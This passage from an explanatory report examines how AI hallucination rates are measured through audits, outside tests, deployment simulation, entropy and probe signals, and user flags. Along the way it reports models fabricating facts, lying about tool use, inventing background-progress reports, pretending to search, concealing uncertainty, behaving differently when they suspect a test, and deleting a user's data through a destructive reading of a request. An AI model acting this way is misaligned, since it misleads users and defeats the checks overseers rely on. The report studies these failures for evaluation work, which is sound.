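The disadvantage is that each error in the second group now represents about 650 answers in the traffic. If the reviewers had found one error there instead of two, the overall estimate would have been 0.13% rather than 0.19%. The design gives a good estimate for dose answers and a rough one for everything else, which is probably what a health company should want.

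Auditors can also stratify by the automated grader's verdict, checking a large share of the outputs it flagged and a smaller share of those it passed. They can't skip the second group, because it contains the errors the grader missed.

### The Mount Sinai study

In 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a generative tool built into the patient records at Mount Sinai, a group of seven hospitals. The tool, made by the records company Epic, summarises a patient's notes for clinicians. They evaluated 706 summaries from 445 hospital visits and stays. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results.

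The 12% in the headline is a share of individual claims, not of summaries or of time. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units", or small claims, and found that 11.79% were hallucinated. On average, that is about seven of the 60 units in each summary. Like any claim-level rate, it doesn't show how many summaries contained a serious error, which is what a doctor relying on one would want to know.

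The figure also comes from an automated detector rather than a human audit. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries, and physicians then checked its results on another five, containing 295 units. The physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of the units and disagreed on nine. That 3% disagreement rate is substantial when the measured hallucination rate is 12%. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate could range from about 9% (if all nine were sound claims wrongly flagged) to about 15% (if all nine were missed hallucinations).

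Five summaries are also too few to estimate the detector's accuracy precisely. With the ρ of 0.05 used above, the 295 units would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and the 40,452 units to about 10,000. The uncertainty therefore comes mostly from the small human check. Having physicians review another 50 summaries would have improved the estimate far more than running the detector on thousands more.

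The study's finding on omissions is less direct. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. This figure isn't an omission rate, because hospital notes repeat each other and many are old or irrelevant to the current visit, so a good summary might need only a few. But the tool can't report an allergy that appears only in a note it didn't use. To measure omissions, reviewers would have to list the facts each summary should have contained and count those missing.

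The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries and found that only 37.9% had the same meaning. An auditor who runs the tool again a week later will often be checking a different summary from the one the doctor read, so the hospital has to save the original.

### Audits by outsiders

Journalists and charities also audit AI systems, usually without access to real conversations. One of the largest such audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

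AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that about 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The 20% is the closest of these to a hallucination rate. The 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing source, and EBU (2025) attributes Gemini's higher figure of 76% largely to poor sourcing.

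The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 of its journalists assessed answers to 100 questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then, but warn that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with the first study, so the fall from 51% to 45% is not a reliable measure of progress.

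Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a more continuous audit in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then reviewed by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which covers balance and misinformation.

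The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive topics. However, some presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A reviewer who doesn't know the local rules could easily miss these errors, since the answer may match a genuine government page.

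Repeating the questions was a good way to measure consistency, because a single test might have caught only Sunday's wrong answer or Monday's right one. It shows much less about how the chatbots handle other questions, since the about 1,540 answers each chatbot gave over ten weeks of daily testing were all to the same 22 questions.

The choice of questions can determine the result. In August 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several repeated the misinformation. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* (Full Fact, 2026) counts dozens of major errors in that trial. Two days after it appeared, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots had mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In that test, the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard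 put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Both results can be right because the tests used different falsehoods.

Neither test measures how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Suppose news questions make up 5% of an assistant's traffic and 20% of the answers to them are wrong. Those wrong answers would add one percentage point to the overall error rate, which could still be 2% or 30% depending on the other 95% of the traffic. Even the 20% would apply only if users asked the same sort of news questions as the auditors, in similar words. Users also ask follow-up questions and supply personal details, which a list of fixed questions leaves out.

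Outsiders can still prove that an error occurs and recurs. By asking every chatbot the same questions at the same time, they can also compare products on those questions. In October 2026, researchers working for a nonprofit put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an account of NPR's reporting, says that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that errors in 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in 10. (Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.) These figures are more relevant than they would be if the researchers had invented the questions, but to estimate how many voters were misled, the researchers would also need to know how often people ask each question.

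If operators gave independent auditors a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, the auditors could estimate the hallucination rate in ordinary use without relying on the operators' own judgement of their systems' answers.

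## The case for forecasts and early-warning signals

Graders and auditors who work on live traffic find errors that users have already received. An operator wants to know whether a new model invents more facts before switching to it, and whether document search has broken before many customers receive unsupported answers. Forecasts and early-warning signals are meant to provide that notice. They are useful only if they are right often enough, and the forecasting method with the most published evidence has a mixed record.

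### How deployment simulation works

That method is deployment simulation, the replaying of past conversations through an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it at OpenAI on several generations of ChatGPT. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and drops everything after it, including the current model's reply.
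2. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Graders label the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

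The main advantage over an ordinary test is that the questions come from users, in the proportions users ask them, with typing errors and half-explained problems included. The new model is also less likely to behave as if it were being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

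A replay covers only one reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. But this limitation may matter more for hallucinations, because models tend to repeat their own earlier mistakes in long conversations, and replaying a single reply can't capture this in the new model.

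The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, programming agents and any conversation with an attached file. The last exclusion makes the study less useful for understanding hallucinations, because a model can easily produce unsupported output when a user asks it to summarize an uploaded document, such as a contract.

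For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, graphic violence and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include lying about tools and asking for needless confirmation. The list does not include ordinary factual errors, so the headline results concern misbehaviour in general.

### How accurate the forecasts were

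The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the challenging prompts for seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which no model produced on those prompts, so they could not show a change in how often it appeared in real use. Across all categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

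OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast with fair accuracy how common each kind of misbehaviour would be. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knew which categories were usually common and which were usually rare would get a high one. Sexual content, for example, was about 30 times as common as unsafe replies about self-harm under GPT-5.4, and it had also been far more common under GPT-5.2.

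A harder test is whether the forecast beats the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4 it did not, on average. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a standard formula:

loss per reply = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies sampled after release and K is the number the grader flagged. The loss is smaller when the actual count is more likely under the forecast. The simulation had a smaller loss than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger. It had the smaller loss in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where forecasts matter most, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories.

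Seven of the categories involve telling the user something false or presenting something uncertain as certain. These are the categories in the study closest to hallucination, and the simulation did worse on them than on the rest.

| Misbehaviour (flags per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
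| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for only two behaviors, lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. But lying about tools is the kind of case early warnings are for. Its rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost the whole rise. Someone relying on the old rate would not have expected it.

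The forecast was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic in its browser tool while behaving as though it had looked something up. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Fabricated facts worsened the average more, because the scoring formula gives common misbehaviour more weight. The simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have lost by about two and a half times as much if lying about tools were excluded instead. The average is weak evidence either way because it depends so heavily on these two categories.

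The history of the forecasts also calls for some caution. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, then replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. They did not look at the results until the next day, so they made the new forecasts blind, but not before the release. They later found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. To their credit, they corrected the mistake and published the history, which few developers have done for any forecast of this kind.

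### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different questions, or because the replay does not reproduce the real product closely enough. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the questions were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay or from chance.

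The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the problem was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. It is encouraging that these errors came from the replay, because engineers can make a replay more realistic, whereas they can't stop users from changing their questions.

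For the median category, the rate also varied more from week to week within one deployment than it did from one model to the next. A change of model made the larger difference only in the quarter or so of categories with the most variation. Part of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. A forecast based on conversations from three months ago may therefore be out of date. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to get wider coverage, but concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

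According to OpenAI, these experiments could not forecast errors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An operator could still forecast an overall hallucination rate of several per cent, but one worried about a particular lethal dosing error would need to replay mostly conversations about drugs.

### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

The two most relevant categories are somewhat narrower than their names suggest. A reply counts as containing fabricated facts only if the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates that it is false, so a sincere mistake about a date does not count. Concealed uncertainty means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete, which also excludes cases where the model is certain but wrong.

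Graders flagged fabricated facts in 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, while OpenAI's 2025 test on typical ChatGPT prompts found a major factual error in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed, but it suggests that most hallucinations fall outside the fabricated-facts category. An operator's rate of fabricated facts could therefore halve while its system gave nearly as many wrong answers as before.

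In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. It compared simulations of the two models instead of comparing a simulation with live traffic. This is a sensible precaution because, if the simulations catch only half of the cases for each model, the ratio between the two rates will still be right even though both rates are too low.

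The 10% figure is still fragile. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations removes that error only to the extent that it affects both models equally. OpenAI also treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed significantly. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

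OpenAI says that the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low and that its grader for them has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of its flags are wrong. Low precision is hard to avoid when an error is rare. If 100 replies in every 100,000 contain a fabricated fact, a grader that catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of the others will flag about 300 replies, of which 200 are sound. If a new model fabricates facts twice as often, the number of flags will rise by only a third.

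The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to tell a fabrication from an honest mistake. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. The measured rate of fabricated facts could therefore fall just because the model has stopped writing down that it is making something up.

An operator could still use deployment simulation to forecast ordinary hallucinations. OpenAI notes that the method could estimate any property of a model's behaviour in use, and an operator could replace the misbehaviour graders with one that checks claims against documents or the web. This forecast would also need far fewer replays than one for misbehaviour, because factual errors are much more common.

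A bank that rents its model from a supplier could do the same with its own chat logs before accepting an upgrade. It would have to save the passages its search returned at the time, or rerun the search, though the documents may have changed. This is probably the most useful form of the method for an assistant that answers from a fixed set of documents, because the bank can reproduce nearly all of the model's input.

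### Simulating agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. If an unreleased model tries to delete a file during a test, the real file should not be deleted. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools and the result of each command.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a programming agent. When the simulator had only the conversation, its invented results were poor. A judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

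Later models have been more likely to suspect that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received fewer flags than its predecessor for minor problems, including concealed uncertainty. But an agent that suspects a test may report its work more honestly than it would in ordinary use, so the forecast for false reports could be too low.

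### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in live ChatGPT traffic.

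The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide margin, but the conversations were two to three years old, and about two thirds had at most two user messages. In the study by Williams and colleagues, which used three of the five models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

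The method was least accurate for the categories that matter most here. Sheahan and Carroll group fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools with three other categories that they link to agents and tool use, and report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. They also give an average error of 3.6 times for all the misalignment categories, so the two figures must come from different calculations. People in 2023 were mostly chatting with a model that had no tools, so a modern model given their conversations has little occasion to lie about using tools.

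Outsiders also can't usually see a model's reasoning, and without it, it is hard to tell when the model is hiding doubts. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

An outsider trying to forecast hallucinations would do better to check a model's claims against evidence, which does not require the model's reasoning. The result would be how often the model is wrong on questions people asked in 2023. Researchers could use it to compare suppliers, since every model would get the same questions, but it would be a poor estimate of any supplier's current hallucination rate.

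### Disagreement between repeated answers

Other signals are available when a system answers. An operator can use them to prevent an error before sending the reply, for example by having the system abstain or by passing the question to a person. Adding the signals up only at the end of the day gives a quicker reading than an audit, but no advance notice.

One such signal is disagreement. A model that has learned a fact will usually give the same answer each time, perhaps in different words, while a model that is guessing will often give several. Semantic entropy, a measure that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described in *Nature* in 2024, puts a number on this. The system generates several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those with the same meaning, usually by checking whether each answer implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the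 entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a bank's assistant answers a question about overdraft fees ten times. Five answers mean £10, three mean £12 and two mean that there is no fee. "Ten pounds a month" and "the monthly charge is £10" go in the same group. The entropy is:

H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.49

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed. The bank could set a limit of, say, 1 bit and have the assistant abstain above it.

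Suppose the fee rose to £15 last month, but the assistant is still reading last year's price list. It will answer "£10" all ten times, so the entropy will be 0, the best possible score, even though every customer gets the wrong fee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and aimed their method at arbitrary errors rather than consistent ones. Consistent errors may well be more harmful in a deployed system, since a single learned error or outdated document can mislead everyone who asks the same question.

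Semantic entropy also raises false alarms when a question has many good answers, such as a request for a cat's name. Two long answers may agree on nine points and differ on the tenth, so the operator has to split long answers into claims and test each one. Generating every answer ten times also takes a lot of compute, though an operator that wanted only a daily trend could run the test on a small random sample.

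### Probes of a model's internal state

While a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be a hallucination. Running a probe takes much less computation than generating ten answers, and it can make its prediction before the model starts writing.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) built probes for eight models that answer questions about images. They asked each model 10,000 questions, and an automated grader compared the answers with reference answers. They trained the probes on the activations for 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The activations at the end of the question, just before the answer began, were usually the most informative.

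For seven of the eight models, probes at that point had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen sound answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the eighth model, FastVLM-7B, the probe scored only 0.61, and a probe at a different point reached 0.70. The best point to probe therefore varies between models, and an operator that changes models will have to retrain and retest its probe.

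A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One that scores 0.93 might catch 85% of hallucinations while wrongly flagging 15% of sound answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will flag about 43 of them and about 143 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flags will be right. That may be good enough for choosing which answers to send for a slower check, but a system that abstained on every flag would refuse nearly a fifth of all questions.

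The results may also overstate how well the probes work. The 10,000 questions came from six existing tests, including one made up of deliberate traps and another about visual illusions. If the models hallucinated much more on some of these tests than on others, a probe could score well just by recognising which test a question came from. Dividing the same six tests at random into training and checking sets doesn't rule this out. Trying the probes on a seventh test would give more convincing evidence, and trying them on real users' questions would be better still.

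A probe can in principle detect an error that the model repeats with confidence, if confident errors look different from knowledge inside the model. But if the model has learned something false, there may be no such difference. A probe also can't detect an error in the documents the model is given, because the model may be reading an outdated price list correctly. A probe that runs before the answer starts will miss errors that occur partway through a long reply. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet generally don't have.

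### Failed searches

If an assistant that answers from documents searches and finds nothing, or only passages with little connection to the question, it has to abstain or fall back on what it learned in training. Operators can count these failed searches without a grader, and a search outage will show up in the count within minutes.

How many hallucinations result from failed searches depends on the model. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to admit this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it more than ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Suppose searches fail for 2% of questions. If the model hides the failure half of the time, 1% of its answers will contain an undisclosed search failure. If another model hides it a tenth as often,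 the figure falls to 0.1%, although the operator's dashboard shows the same number of failed searches. Operators must therefore reassess what a given search failure rate implies each time they change models.

Counting search failures also misses errors that occur when the search succeeds. The outdated price list is a good match for a question about fees, so the system records a success. The model may also get the right passage but make a claim that the passage doesn't support, as GPT-5.2-thinking often did in the *HalluHard* tests.

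### Fixed test questions

A company can also write a few hundred questions with known answers and test its assistant on them every morning, and again after every change to the model, its instructions or the documents. Testing a changed system before customers can use it gives advance warning of problems. Since the questions stay the same, a worse score can't be the result of customers asking harder ones.

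The team should look at which answers changed as well as at the total. Suppose the assistant usually gets 10 of 200 questions wrong and today gets 14 wrong. If the four extra errors are scattered over different subjects, they may be the model's normal variation, and running the questions again would help to show whether they are. If all four are about mortgages and someone reorganised the mortgage pages the day before, the team can treat them as a real problem without a statistical test.

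Unlike semantic entropy and search statistics, these questions can catch an error that the model repeats with complete confidence, because they compare its answer with something outside the system. But they only catch errors on subjects the company thought to include. Two hundred questions cover very little of what customers might ask, and they are likely to be the straightforward, well-known ones. The reference answers also go out of date. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and nobody updates the test, the test will mark the correct fee as wrong and pass an assistant that still uses the old list.

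### The test for a leading indicator

All of these signals are substitutes for what an operator wants to know, so each must predict the errors that a later audit finds. This also applies to organisational signals, such as the share of planned reviews that staff complete.

The easier half of the test concerns single answers. A company could rank a month's answers by their warning score and have reviewers, who can't see the scores, check 300 from the top tenth and 300 from the rest. Suppose they find errors in 12% of the first group and 4% of the second. The signal works, in that high-scoring answers are three times as likely to be wrong. But the second group is nine times as large, so three quarters of all wrong answers would reach users without a warning. The reviewers should look closely at these unflagged errors, because the confidently stated errors will be among them.

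The other half, which takes much longer, is to check whether the audited error rate rises after the signal rises. A signal that ranks answers well can still fail this test, for example because its average drifts whenever customers ask longer questions. A company that releases one update a month will have only 12 comparisons after a year, and with so few, a correlation must be above about 0.58 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The company should also check whether the signal predicts next month's error rate better than assuming it will equal this month's. Deployment simulation did not beat that assumption for GPT-5.4.

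Deployment simulation has so far passed a weaker version of the test. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with labels that the same GPT-5 graders gave to real replies after release. OpenAI had already validated these graders, but a grader that misses some kind of error will miss it in both the forecast and the check, so the two will agree. A human audit of a random sample of the real replies would show whether the forecasts predicted actual errors or only the grader's verdicts.

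Acting on a warning makes the warning harder to evaluate. If a forecast leads a company to delay a release and fix the model, the predicted errors never happen, and the forecast looks like a false alarm. To check the forecast, the company can keep the rejected version and have auditors review its replies to replayed conversations. Customers never see these replies, so this is better than releasing the faulty model to a few users, which would mean knowingly misleading them.

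## The case for counting user reports and harm

Complaints, corrections and court cases record harm that has already happened, whereas forecasts and early-warning signals are meant to predict it. These records come too late for the people concerned, but the main reason to count them is that the consequences of an error matter more than the error. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of the price of a government report, about AU$440,000, because it contained invented academic references and an invented quotation. A hallucination rate would have counted those references the same way as invented ones in a student's notes.

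Users also know things that graders and auditors don't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. Relying on out-of-date sources, the assistant named a much weaker earthquake somewhere else. When the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Having felt the earthquake, the user knew this was wrong, but a grader that searched the web might well have found the same out-of-date pages and passed the answer.

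### Collecting reports and reactions

The most direct signal is an error flag, which a user sends by pressing a button and perhaps choosing a reason such as "factually wrong". It is attached to a particular reply, so a reviewer can look that reply up. A thumbs-down takes less effort, but a user may press it because the answer was rude, slow or too long. In both cases, the operator hears only from people who suspected a problem and bothered to report it. The most convincing hallucinations are the least likely to attract a flag, and may even earn a thumbs-up. (Using such ratings to train a model creates further problems, which belong with the effects of targets.)

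Operators can also look at what users do after they get an answer. Software can count how often users rephrase the question they just asked. Some do so because the answer was bad, but others because their first question was unclear. If the assistant drafts text, the operator can compare the draft with the version the user saved. Many edits only change the style, so someone has to pick out those that correct a fact. A lack of edits may mean that nobody read the draft carefully, as the NYU Langone pilot with junior doctors suggests.

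Abandoned use is the hardest reaction to interpret. A user who leaves after one reply may have given up on the assistant or may have got what she needed, and a user who believed a false answer will look the same as one who was satisfied with a correct one.

Complaints usually describe an error's consequences, such as a missed payment, but people who never traced the loss to the assistant won't name it as the cause. If a bank's chatbot misstates a deadline, the customer may complain about the late fee without mentioning the chatbot. To find these cases, the bank would have to search the chat logs of customers who dispute fees. A log of corrections contains only errors that staff have confirmed, so it has few false alarms. But a team that investigates more reports will make more corrections, so a rising count may mean that the team is finding a larger share of the errors.

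Staff can also file incident reports when a hallucination causes harm or nearly does, if they recognise the cause and are willing to report it. Public databases collect incidents from many organisations. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026, and the OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor for policymakers. Both cover AI harms of every kind. Incident 1,697, for example, is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. An operator can search these databases for failures it hasn't thought of, but can't use their totals to estimate how often its own system hallucinates.

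### What a count of flags can hide

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers in a month and 5% of them are wrong. Users flag 1% of the wrong answers. They also flag 0.05% of the correct ones, perhaps because they misremember a fact. The operator receives 500 flags on the 50,000 wrong answers and 475 on the 950,000 correct ones. Users are 20 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one, yet almost half of the 975 flags are mistaken.

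| Situation | Wrong answers | Flags on wrong answers | Flags on sound answers | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 500 | 475 | 975 |
| Error rate halves | 25,000 | 250 | 488 | 738 |
| Users notice half as many errors | 50,000 | 250 | 475 | 725 |
| New button doubles all flagging | 50,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1,950 |
| Error rate halves and new button doubles flagging | 25,000 | 500 | 975 | 1,475 |

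If engineers halve the error rate, flags fall by only 24%, because users still mistakenly flag correct answers. If the error rate stays at 5% but users notice half as many errors because the errors are more plausible, flags fall by 26%. An operator that looked only at the total number of flags could not tell these two cases apart.

A more prominent report button can raise the number of flags even if the error rate stays the same. If the button doubles the chance that users flag any given answer, the total rises to 1,950. If the error rate halves in the same month, flags still rise by 51%. To measure the button's effect, the operator can show it to a random half of users while everyone uses the same model.

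Checking the flags against evidence removes part of the problem. Reviewers would confirm 500 of the original 975 flags and 250 after the error rate halved, so the confirmed count would fall in proportion to the error rate. But it would still double with the new button and fall if errors became harder to notice.

To turn confirmed flags into an error rate, the operator would also need to know what share of errors users flag. A random audit could supply this share, but it would also measure the error rate directly, so the operator would no longer need flags to estimate it. For example, if an audit found that 5% of answers were wrong, there would be about 50,000 errors, and the 500 confirmed flags would be 1% of them. Flags are more useful for spotting sudden problems between audits and for giving engineers real failures to study.

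### Testing new models on flagged conversations

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. It removes identifying details and has the new model respond. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers these conversations as well as fact-heavy and high-stakes ones, and uses the same kind of web-connected grader as the company's 2025 test.

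OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

The reports on GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September add a measure of whether the new model repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Presumably, many of the responses that avoided the flagged error contained a different one. Someone who looked only at repeated errors would have overestimated the improvement.

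According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, which give the model little time to reason.

All three reports include OpenAI's warning that the rates they give are not production rates, and the difference between the two could be very large. In the example of the million answers, 51% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

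Comparisons between models on flagged conversations can also be misleading. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. If a company tests both on conversations that users of the first model flagged, the first will do much worse, although the two are equally accurate. Using conversations from several older models, as OpenAI seems to do, reduces this bias. GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts, which is a modest sign that the bias doesn't explain all of its gains. But testing a new model on old failures doesn't measure how often it gets something wrong that its predecessors got right.

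The measure of repeated errors is also reliable only if users' flags are correct. If a user flagged a correct date as wrong, a new model that gave the same date would appear to have repeated an error. Someone therefore has to check the flags before they go into the test.

### Finding unknown failures from users' reactions

Many users who receive a bad answer don't report it, but their later messages may show that something went wrong. In January 2026, Sheahan described how OpenAI uses these reactions to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood gets worse. They check whether anything ChatGPT did might explain the change, and quote the evidence. They also group similar problems so that researchers can see patterns.

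In one of Sheahan's examples, the assistant repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and made up progress reports. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted this. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data and later reported that the macro had deleted all the data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant had chosen the more destructive interpretation without asking. A grader that read only the code might not have seen a problem.

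Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes them a good place to look for failures, but most failures may be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. The conversations with worsening mood would then contain less than a tenth of all violations. Searching only these conversations is particularly likely to miss hallucinations, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to be upset.

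The reasoning models also picked up known differences between versions of ChatGPT without being told what to look for, including fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is some evidence that they detect real problems. In a separate test, they scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared their judgments with human experts'. More capable models found more of the real problems, raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately. An operator that switches to a more capable model for this work will therefore probably find more failures, even if its assistant makes no more than before.

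### Invented citations in court

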